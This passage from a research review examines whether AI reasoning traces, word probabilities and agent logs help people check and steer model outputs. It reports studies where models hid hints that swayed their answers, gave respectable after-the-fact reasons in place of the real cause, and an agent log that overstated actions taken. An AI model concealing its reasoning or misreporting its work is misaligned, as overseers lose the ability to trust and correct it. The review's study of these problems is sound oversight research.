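Chen and colleagues suggest reducing false marks by requiring several checking methods to agree, and they hope to do so without missing more errors. But if the software marks a sentence only when both the current method and another one flag it, the change can only remove marks, so the software would still miss every error it misses now.

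## Whether the steps shown are the ones that produced the answer

Correcting a mistake in a reasoning trace will correct the answer only if the answer depended on the faulty step. A model can write out one line of reasoning and get its answer some other way. Someone who finds a mistake in the trace will probably still assume that it led to the answer and that fixing it will fix the answer.

### Checking an argument and explaining an answer

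For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the steps shown produced the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model a problem about an invented people, the Huhulians, in which 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model was asked what share of all Huhulians have at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and answered 7.2%. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this, and the check would be just as good if the model had memorised the answer and hadn't used the steps to reach it.

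Checking that the reasons in a trace are true isn't enough to judge whether a recommendation is fair. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. Only the name on each CV changed, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Names like these can change a model's decision, but traces almost never mention them. If the trace describes the candidate as overqualified, a manager can confirm that from the CV. But she still won't know whether the model would have made the same objection under another name.

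The manager needs a faithful trace, which reflects what the model relied on, while the person with the calculator needs a valid one, in which each step is correct and follows from the others. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a faithful trace can still be wrong. Editing a step can change the answer only if the answer depends on that step. If the model goes straight from the prompt to the answer, which *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a shortcut, the edit will have no effect.

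### Planting a hint

Researchers can test faithfulness by asking a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B when the hint is added, a faithful trace should show that the hint influenced the answer.

faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

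According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that such hints changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, then tested two reasoning models. When hints influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete.

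Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates depend partly on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 switched answers gave overall rates up to 13 points apart. A rough keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. A reader who sees the trace is therefore much more likely to discover the hint's influence than one who sees only the answer.

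*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace that fails this test may still have influenced the answer. For such cases, it proposes a second test, which replaces the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace contributed to it even though it never mentioned the hint.

Macar and colleagues studied how a hint influences a model's answer when the trace doesn't mention it. They took traces that a model had written after seeing a hint towards a wrong answer, removed the hint from the prompt, and had the model continue from different points in the trace. The model chose the hinted answer more often when it was given more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall. The word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had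 seen a hint. A reader checking such a trace for a false sentence may therefore not find one.

### Changing a step

The other main approach is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with dots. In the Huhulian problem, they changed 24% to 20% in the trace. The model continued from the altered figure and reached 6%, which was not among the options, then chose 4.67%.

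Compared with giving no reasoning, reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Dots in place of reasoning didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit came from what the text contained and not just from the extra computation. The model predates reasoning models and typically wrote about four sentences, so these percentages are weak evidence about current products.

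Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern in newer but small models. For problems a model had solved correctly, they put an error into one step of its solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows the share of these attempts that ended in a wrong answer.

| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
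| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The school maths errors were changed numbers or operations, while the others were false statements, so the columns aren't quite comparable. But when Jia and Mu changed numbers in hard arithmetic problems, Gemma went wrong 64.5% of the time, so difficulty seems to matter more than the kind of error. The hard-reasoning figures are probably too high because the software marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample that two people labelled by hand, Gemma's rate was 24% instead of 44%, still higher than for the easier tasks.

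Users can't infer from these rates how often their own corrections will work, because the researchers added errors to sound reasoning rather than correcting faulty reasoning, as a user would. A model that can do the sum on its own may ignore a wrong number but still use a correct one.

When editing a step changes the answer, the original trace may look more faithful than it was. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had Qwen3-4B follow chains of two to six invented facts. When they replaced the name in one step with another, the model gave the answer implied by the new name 88.2% of the time. When they left the text alone and changed only the model's internal activity at that step, using activity recorded when the step contained the other name, it gave that answer 76.9% of the time. The gap was widest, at 20 points, on the shortest chains.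 The 88% figure is more relevant to a user who wants a different answer, since she can edit only the text, but the 77% figure is better evidence of whether the step explains the original answer. Both figures come from an artificial task in which each fact leads to the next, which favours a close connection between the steps and the answer.

### Asking the model why

Users can also ask for an explanation afterwards. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how reliable such explanations are. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein almost always appeared in that list. The researchers then inserted into the reasoning trace a sentence about avoiding Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Across 50 such lists, similar insertions reduced how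 often the expected item appeared by 56 to 93 percentage points.

When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models gave the inserted reason 14%, 35% and 71% of the time. With absurd reasons, such as hatred of humans, the rates were 1%, 5% and 18%. The models mostly gave a more respectable reason instead, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. In these cases the later explanation left out the real cause, which was in the trace. Because the researchers wrote the inserted reasons, the test doesn't show how often models misreport reasons that they produced themselves. A model also can't consult its trace if the service has discarded it, as DeepSeek's usually does between messages.

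### Finding the step that matters

Someone who wants to edit a trace has to choose a step, and the text is a poor guide. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it:

importance = (chance of the same final answer after the step) − (chance before it)

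In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, which had no effect on the chance of reaching its final answer. A similar-looking remark later, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, raised that chance from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a wrong sign. Only about 2% of the steps in the main test set had a clear effect. A step can also be essential to the argument and still have no measured effect if the model would have written something equivalent anyway.

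Du and colleagues then trained other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Among the 0.5% of steps these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were actually important when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. The important step in a wrong answer was often the one that announced the answer, which is easy to recognise but doesn't show users what caused the error they need to fix.

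People did little better than chance in a related test. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 graduates a sentence from a trace and four earlier sentences, and asked which one of the four, if removed, would make the model write something different at that point. The graduates chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%.

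The test may be harder than it sounds. In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the sentence in question was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the earlier sentence that gave the distance made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the problem. Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did make a difference, because the model then began by working out what to find first. The final answer might well have been the same. The experiment shows that readers can't predict how a trace would unfold without a given sentence, but it doesn't show that they can't find the step that led to a wrong answer.

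### Making an edit work

A user who finds the right step may still have trouble changing the result. In role-play scenarios where a model decides whether to expose someone's private information, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other traces had almost no effect on the decision. The effects were much larger when they had the model generate alternatives and kept one with the intended meaning. In a tool such as Hippo, regenerating a step might therefore work better than rewriting it. However, the sentence about Einstein worked very well even though it was handwritten. Perhaps a specific instruction affects a model's output more than a general expression of doubt does.

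Old mistakes can also remain in the steps that follow a user's edit. *Deep Interaction* (2026) deals with this by emphasising the user's change and hiding the numbers in later steps, so that the model keeps the method but not the faulty results. Even mistakes the model has abandoned can do harm. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that deleting failed attempts from a trace made the model more accurate when it continued.

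This may be an advantage of editing over chat, where the faulty reasoning can stay in the conversation alongside the correction. *Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) combines editing with chat. A fact-checker comments in ordinary language, the software turns the comments into changes to the trace, and the model continues from the edited version. Human evaluators preferred this to a dialogue and judged the verdicts better. In the automated tests, a language model with access to the published fact-check played the expert, so those tests measure how well the system uses good feedback, not how easily people can provide it.

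Prompt chains connect the steps to the answer more dependably. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that errors in the steps changed the final answer more often when the model handled each sub-question in a separate call than when it wrote one continuous trace. A later call that receives only the output of earlier ones can't use the original request to work around an edit. For the same reason, it can't recover from a user's mistake.

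### Reasoning that helps models and reasoning that people can read

Developers train reasoning models mainly to get the right answer, and the text that helps with this may not suit a reader. Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning traces and had people rate each kind. Three of the four models became most accurate when trained on DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, which people found the hardest to follow. People gave the best ratings to short traces generated by a program designed to make them correct, but these were among the least useful for training.

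The ratings also show that readers can misjudge completeness. People gave the raw traces 3.33 out of five for having no major gaps or missing steps, and gave the summaries 4.54. The summaries were shortened versions of the same traces, so they almost certainly didn't contain more of the steps. People seem to have rated how smoothly the text read rather than how complete it was.

Training on text can help even when the text has nothing to do with the problem. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems like those in their training, without ever producing a valid trace. The two experiments show that a trace can improve a model's accuracy without being a good explanation, which is a reason to write a separate text for the user. They don't show that a large reasoning model ignores its own trace.

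### What a summary changes

A summary is such a text, but a second model writes it from the reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the full reasoning, and that one presented a tentative recollection as a definite value. Such a change removes a doubt that could have prompted the reader to check. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which assessed OpenAI models on 22 human rights cases, did not score the summaries because they were often empty and might not reflect the reasoning.

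Readers lose little from a summary that keeps the calculation if they only want to check the argument, but they lose more if they want to know why the model gave its answer. The hint tests used the models' full reasoning, and a summariser that cuts four-fifths of the text could easily drop a passing mention of a professor's opinion.

### What an imperfect trace can still reveal

A trace can be useful without being a complete record. When the delivery trace mentions a possible bank holiday, the shop assistant can check a calendar, which will show whether there is one even if that possibility had no effect on the model's answer.

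Emmons and colleagues (2025), whom Du and colleagues cite, found that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, which fits the results on easy and hard problems. An error in the trace should therefore worry a reader more when the problem is hard for the model. On school maths, Gemma still reached the right answer after about 96% of the planted errors. But readers are least able to check the steps on hard problems, and the persuasion argument applies most strongly there.

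A bias can affect what a trace says even if the trace never mentions it. In the hiring experiment, the model made different points about the same CV when the name changed. These points accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men, although the relationship was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. To detect this, Macar and colleagues needed 500 traces for each name on each CV. A manager with one trace could change the name and run the request again, but the model's decisions on these CVs also varied between identical requests. She would have to run the request many times under each name, and could then compare the interview recommendation rates without reading the traces.

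## Whether word probabilities and alternative outputs are more useful than written reasoning

A reasoning trace can leave out what determined the answer. Word probabilities largely avoid this problem because the software uses them to choose each word. However, they measure how likely a word is to come next, not how likely a statement is to be true.

### How one word rules out others

Suppose a model has written "Your order". The most likely next words are "arrives", with a probability of 50%, and "should", with 40%. After "arrives", the most likely words are "on" (40%) and "tomorrow" (30%). After "should", the next word is almost certainly "arrive" (90%).

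| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| "arrives on" | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% |
| "arrives tomorrow" | 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% |
| "should arrive" | 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% |

Software that always picks the most likely next word would write "arrives on", even though "should arrive" is the more likely phrase as a whole. Choosing "arrives" first rules out "should arrive".

Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several continuations at each step. With a beam width of two, the software keeps both "arrives" and "should" after the first step. It then extends each one and keeps the two most likely results, "should arrive" and "arrives on". It repeats this at every step and normally shows the user only the most likely final text.

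### Editing a tree of continuations

*generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) draws a model's possible continuations as a tree of tokens, with thicker lines leading to more likely tokens. Users can choose a less likely branch, edit or delete a token, or have the model continue from any point.

In their example, a journalist uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write about the United States. The most likely branch gets stuck repeating "of immigrants", so the journalist chooses the second branch, which continues "from all over the globe". Later the journalist replaces an invented population of 1.5 million with the correct figure and adds the size of the economy. This edit affects the text that follows, in which the model calls America the largest economy in the world.

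Six people without expertise in language models tried this task with a researcher. They all found the tool easy to use, and the tree helped them spot repetitions. But they disliked the amount of manual work, and one described the model as "working against him". Four linguists used another version to compare how models continue slightly different prompts. One linguist objected that showing only the top few words is misleading when many are about equally likely.

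No participant used a version without the tree, and nobody judged the finished texts, so the study shows people can operate the tool but not that it improves their writing. The tree also grows quickly. At a beam width of three, a 300-token reply has about 900 entries, which may be why participants suggested working with whole sentences instead. Chat products often draw words at random, so a beam search tree would show their users what the model might have written, but not how it produced the reply.

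### Uncertain words and uncertain facts

A low probability can mean that the model has several good ways to say the same thing. Suppose someone asks on Monday 4 May when a parcel will come. The model gives "tomorrow" 45%, "Tuesday" 30%, "5" (the start of "5 May") 20% and "Wednesday" 5%. No word reaches 50%, but three of them name the same day:

probability of a claim = sum of the probabilities of all the ways to word it = 45% + 30% + 20% = 95%

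Software that highlights every word with a probability below 50% would mark "tomorrow" as doubtful, although the model strongly favours that day. The model may also give the wrong day a probability close to 100% if it has miscounted the days earlier in the text.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, point out the same problem in code, where a new variable could have any of several names. A programmer who sees the name highlighted may look for an error that isn't there. They therefore compared highlighting the words the model was least likely to generate with highlighting the words programmers were most likely to change.

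Thirty programmers at a technology company each corrected three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex model, with a limit of ten minutes per program.

| | No highlights | Improbable words | Words likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

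Highlighting improbable words did not reliably help programmers on any measure. They were reliably faster when the software highlighted words they were likely to edit than when it highlighted improbable ones, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

The highlights for likely edits nearly gave participants the answers, because they were based on corrections other programmers had already made to the same programs. Six of nine programmers had corrected each program, and the software highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. In one program, the only highlight was an extra "0", and deleting it was enough to pass every test. The study therefore shows that accurate highlights can save time, but a tool for new code would have to predict the edits. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a tool on records of how programmers change generated code.

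Even accurate highlights may not help everyone. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of highlighting with 42 professional editors of machine translations. How well the highlights worked depended on the subject of the text, the language and the editor's speed. The effects of human-made and automatic highlights differed only modestly, so more accurate highlights might improve the editors' work only a little.

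### When highlighting helped

Probabilities should be more informative for numbers than for other text, because there are fewer ways to write a number. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), 120 people used a search tool based on GPT-3 to find which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length. For some people, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Others saw the same red highlights, with the remaining measurements in green.

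On the last of three comparisons, the tool's first reply often contained a wrong measurement to which the model had assigned a low probability. Of the people who saw no highlights, 26% chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours, a large and reliable improvement.

The highlights seem to have worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people whose first question covered the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 with highlights asked a useful follow-up on the last task. On the task before it, where the tool was usually right, 5 of 24 did. Without highlights, only 2 of 19 did so on either task.

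But the experiment made the warning and the check unusually reliable. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first in the last task. Low probabilities therefore tended to coincide with errors, and people who asked again got a reply based on the right figures. With an ordinary chatbot, asking again might produce the same mistake. This is good evidence that people respond to clear warnings when checking is easy, but weaker evidence that raw probabilities provide them.

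### Adding probabilities to written reasoning

A larger experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, comes closer to comparing word probabilities with reasoning steps. In it, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with access to replies from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Everyone saw the same replies, which included the model's reasoning, and could open links or search the web.

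One group saw only the reply. A second also saw improbable words highlighted. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with an uncertainty score that the model generated as text. The last group saw one such score for the whole reply.

| | Reply only | Uncertain words | Uncertain steps | One score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67% | 73% | 67% | 66% |
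| Answered correctly | 66% | 65% | 65% | 62% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

People who saw uncertain words highlighted agreed with the model reliably more often than those who saw only the reply, but they were no more accurate. Agreement rose by about 6 points when the model was right and by 6 to 11 points when it was wrong, depending on which of the paper's two sets of figures is correct. This resembles the pattern expected from written reasoning that persuades people without informing them. Perhaps people assumed that the parts without highlights were sound. Some found the highlights useful for deciding what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

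People who saw the diagram of steps opened links and searched the web less often than those who saw only the reply, although the paper gives conflicting figures for how much less. They were also less confident in their own answers. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere.

Neither display improved judgement, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either word probabilities or reasoning steps. It also couldn't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the scores' source, because the word scores came from the model's probabilities while the step scores were the model's own estimates. The researchers did not correct the word or whole-reply scores for overconfidence. The replies were short explanations, so the experiment did not test full reasoning traces.

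### Comparing finished answers

Another approach is to have the model answer the same question several times and see where the answers disagree. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this. The tool compares only finished answers, so it does not show how the model arrived at any of them.

RELIC displays one answer and uses the others to check it:

1. A language model splits the displayed answer into single claims, such as "Rodrigo is Spanish".
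2. It turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?"
3. Another model looks for a reply to that question in each of the other answers.
4. The software groups replies that mean the same thing, such as "Spanish" and "from Spain".

Small bars above the text show how many answers support or contradict each detail. Users can click on a detail to read the alternatives, or edit the text and have the software check it again.

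Grouping answers by meaning accounts for different wordings of the same fact. In the formative study, one participant said that a low probability could just reflect a choice between "footballer" and "football player". The tool also saves work, since people who compared answers by hand struggled to track more than about three.

Rerunning a reasoning model from the start may be more useful than highlighting words in its final answer by probability. If the model has already reached "Tuesday" in its reasoning trace, it will probably repeat "Tuesday" in the answer with near certainty, even if it could easily have reached "Wednesday". A new run could reveal that alternative.

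Ten people used RELIC to check a short biography of the designer Don Featherstone. They rated RELIC 5.70 out of 7 for ease of use, but 4.60 for how confident they felt using it. They all edited the text more than once, and said they would normally never ask a chatbot the same question several times to compare its answers.

Cheng and colleagues say their study demonstrates better verification, but it had no comparison group and did not measure how many errors people found. The evidence is about what people did and how they felt.

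One case shows how alternatives can be useful even when most of them agree on something false. Most of the answers gave Featherstone's birthplace as Leominster, Massachusetts, so a score based on agreement alone would have favoured that town. Only one answer mentioned Worcester, in the same state, which was correct. One participant noticed the disagreement and shortened the sentence to say only that Featherstone was born in Massachusetts, which is vaguer but true.

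People also differed in how they treated details that most of the answers left out. Some deleted them, while others kept them unless another answer contradicted them. Deleting them is safer, but it can remove true facts that weren't relevant to the other answers.

### From marked words to explained doubts

The newest of these experiments tested whether people make better use of probabilities when software explains what might be wrong. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained a small statistical model to estimate whether a statement is factually supported, using signals from text generation such as word probabilities. This addresses part of the wording problem, because the model estimates factual support and not just how likely the next word is.

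Their tool lists the most doubtful parts of a reply in order. For each one, it describes a possible error, such as a mix-up between two places, and suggests how to check it. The comparison version used the same statistical model but only labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. People could make up to five checks on each reply before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

| | Explained doubts | Sentence labels |
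|---|---|---|
| Average time | 22.3 min | 28.8 min |
| Checks spent on statements without an error, out of 5 | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Checked statements judged correctly | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 5.56 |

All these differences were reliable except the one in correct judgements. The explained doubts helped people choose which statements to check, but did not clearly help them judge whether those statements were right. About 97% of the statements they checked with the new tool contained an error, so someone who called them all wrong would have scored higher than the participants did. Some of that gap may come from participants deferring judgement.

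The paper reports 18 participants, but several of these averages are impossible for 18 people and possible for 16, so the results may leave out two participants. Both versions used probabilities, so the study tests how to present probabilities, not whether they help.

The shorter time may have had a drawback, as six participants worried that following the list broke up their reading or made them overlook other parts of the reply. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Mei and colleagues measured how well people used their five checks, so an error that the tool missed would have lowered its scores only slightly.

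### Drafts that change all at once

Diffusion language models produce another kind of intermediate step. They typically start with text in which every word is hidden or random, then fill in or revise many positions at once over several rounds. An interface could display the draft after each round, so the shop assistant might see "Your order should ... Wednesday" before the model fills in the middle.

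Such a draft could let users fix one part early and have the model fit the rest around it, including the words that come before. A model that writes from left to right would have to rewrite those words separately. But changes between drafts would be as hard to interpret as low probabilities, since the model may change a word either to correct a fact or to phrase it differently.

The experiments used GPT-3, Codex, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-8B (the model behind U-Lens), which all write one token at a time. So the results can't show whether people would steer a changing draft well, or notice an error in it before the text was finished.

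## Whether the findings carry over to agents with long runs

An agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools, such as a web browser, and decides what to do next after seeing the result of each action. Most experiments so far tested answers that a person could check in a few minutes, but some agents work for hours or days. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, point out that studying everything an agent has done uses up some of the time the user hoped to save.

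Suppose the shop assistant has an agent email 100 customers their delivery dates. For each customer, the agent looks up the order, enters it in the delivery calculator and sends an email. Reading all 300 actions at ten seconds each would take her 50 minutes. If the agent has set the calculator to the wrong country, she could find the mistake by checking any one order. But if it has misread a single order, checking ten at random gives her only a one-in-ten chance of finding the mistake. The customers may also have received the emails before she checks, whereas a wrong date in a chat does no harm until she passes it on.

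### Where a user can step in

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Users can step in at four points. The software first proposes a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept before the software acts. During the run, the user can watch the browser, pause the agent or take over the mouse. The software asks for permission before an action that may be hard to undo. At the end, the user gets the result and can review the actions and screenshots.

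Asking permission for every action would make the agent useless, so the developers sorted the actions by type. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. A second language model determines case by case whether actions in between, such as clicking a button, need approval. If it wrongly classifies a harmful click as not needing approval, the user gets no request.

Different mistakes become visible at different points. The shop assistant's plan might read "Work out each delivery date, then email the customer", which is sound. The calculator's wrong setting appears only in the action log. A request for permission to send the first email might show the delivery date but not the setting.

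### An experiment on approving plans and actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the largest test of these checks. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, with no real money or bookings involved. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent had written a flawed plan and three for which its plan was sound.

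One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Each group had 60 to 64 people. The table shows how often the agent's final result was correct.

| Task | First plan | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
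| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Change some alarms | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Neither kind of involvement reliably improved the average, though each helped with one task. The plan for the currency trades put both trades in one step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it always skipped a trade unless someone split the step in two. For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who approved each action could override that choice, but more than three-quarters of them still ended up with a wrong result.

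Editing also lowered the quality of all three sound plans, and correct results for the alarms fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit only the plan. The rule of one action per step may partly explain this, because an edit can seem sensible and still break the rule. People also could not return to the plan once the agent had started, even if they saw what was wrong with it.

The currency plan shows why a plausible plan is dangerous. It always failed unless someone edited it, yet 89% and 80% of people in the two groups that couldn't edit it said they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. One participant wrote of the plans in general, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

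He and colleagues conclude that involving users does not calibrate their trust, but their measure of trust in plans is flawed. It counts trust as misplaced whenever the plan is imperfect, although the imperfect credit card plan led to a correct result 78% of the time without any help. It also counts trust in the Japan plan as justified, although the agent nearly always failed when it carried out that plan. Across the experiment, about a third of the perfect plans led to a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in an incorrect detail or failed to produce a valid action. Approving a plan therefore gives weak protection against wrong results, even when the user judges plans well.

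People who could edit plans also reported more mental effort and frustration, and they were less confident in the plans than people who just received them. With tools such as Hippo, by contrast, people who worked on the steps became more confident. The lower confidence did not make people warier of the flawed plans in particular, which might have been useful.

### Plans that can change during the run

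Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) avoids one of these problems by letting people revise the plan after seeing some of the results. It is a document editor for scientists in which the agent writes a plan as a list of steps. The user can run one step at a time, correct its output, change later steps, or take over a step themselves. If a step returns a list of papers, for example, the user can delete the irrelevant ones before the agent summarises the rest.

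Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one question from their own work and a chat interface with the same agent for another. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat, a reliable difference. Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the output did not differ reliably. Nobody else judged the output or counted its errors, so the study again shows a gain only in how much control users felt they had.

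People spent 34% of the session inspecting output when they used Cocoa and 54% when they used chat. Feng and colleagues see this as a shift from passive reading to active work, since people spent much more time editing the agent's output with Cocoa. It could also mean that people read the output less carefully. Some used the steps as checkpoints. Two of them went through the list of papers before letting the agent continue, and one pointed out that a late correction would mean rerunning the later steps. Others let the whole plan run and intended to fix problems afterwards, because it was faster.

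Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week on real projects. They kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading and working out the main idea of a paper, than they had in the laboratory. Several had given everything to the agent there because they were short of time or curious about what it would do. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much of the work people want to do themselves.

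### What happened when people supervised Magentic-UI

Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people supervise three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list a website's tuna appetisers, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants gave the system a good usability score of about 75 out of 100, and many liked being able to edit the plan.

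In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants working with an agent got the wrong result in 16 of the 31 attempts that finished: one of nine on the pizza task, five of ten on the recipe task and ten of 12 on the aquarium task. Nine of the 12 participants had found the software easy to use.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was taking prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two. A log can be wrong when it contains the agent's own account of an action, so a screenshot of the basket would have been better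 evidence.

Magentic-UI's most impressive results come from tests in which a language model played the user and had notes on how to solve each problem. Success on 162 test questions rose from 30% to 52%, but the simulated user supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks. The results suggest that good advice helps the agent, but real users often don't know that it needs advice.

### The file names that Claude Code stopped showing

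A change to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, shows how hard it is to choose the right amount of detail. According to Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, the display used to list each file the agent read, with the number of lines. In early 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a single line such as "Read 3 files", and users had to press a key to see the file names.

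According to Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, a digest of a news report, the company wanted a simpler display to let people concentrate on changes to their code and command output. One developer replied that seeing which files Claude reads "helps me catch mistakes early and steer the conversation". Others wanted the file names for security checks, or to interrupt a run before it wasted tokens. WXLCKNO, in *Claude Code Update Removes File Path Visibility, Sparking User Backlash*, reports several requests to restore the names or at least add a switch.

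Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, discussed the change with users online under the username bcherny. In the thread under one of Cherny's posts, one person objected that the "verbose" mode was not the same as the old list of files. Users who tried that mode also complained that it showed far too much and made them lose their place. They no longer had a level of detail between a count of files and the verbose output.

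A programmer watching the agent work can tell from one unexpected file name that it has misunderstood the request, and can stop it before it changes anything. Someone who checks only the finished code will notice the misunderstanding later, and might never notice that the agent failed to read an important file. But someone who returns after an hour may face hundreds of file names, nearly all of them unremarkable. Cat Wu, also of the Claude Code team, told the programmer Simon Willison about reading every permission request "extremely carefully" when the product was new, and often refusing in order to ask whether the agent had checked a particular file. Supervising an agent this way requires knowing which files it has read.

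The complaints come from people who cared enough to post them, and nobody measured whether programmers caught fewer mistakes after the change. Cherny justified another change, which hid Claude's thinking from the display, by saying that "most people don't look at it" and that leaving out the summaries makes the software respond faster. Users can turn the summaries back on. How often people look at a step is a reasonable guide to the default setting but a poor guide to the step's value, since a rarely opened log may still matter a great deal when something has gone wrong.

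### Finding a fact in a log

A better layout can make a full log much easier to search. Zhao and colleagues asked eight people 14 or 15 questions about each of two long runs, such as how long a part of the work took or which files the agent had produced. With AgentGUI, which separates reasoning from actions and shows the run on a timeline, they answered 93% correctly and took 90 seconds per question, compared with 80% and 145 seconds with the agent's standard dashboard. Both differences were reliable, although one score of 50% with the dashboard widened the gap in accuracy.

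The participants knew what they were looking for, and the researchers told them where in the interface to find it. Someone reviewing her own agent's work first has to think of what to check. With a good layout, the shop assistant could find the calculator's country setting in seconds, but only if it occurred to her that the setting might be wrong.

### Summaries and linked evidence

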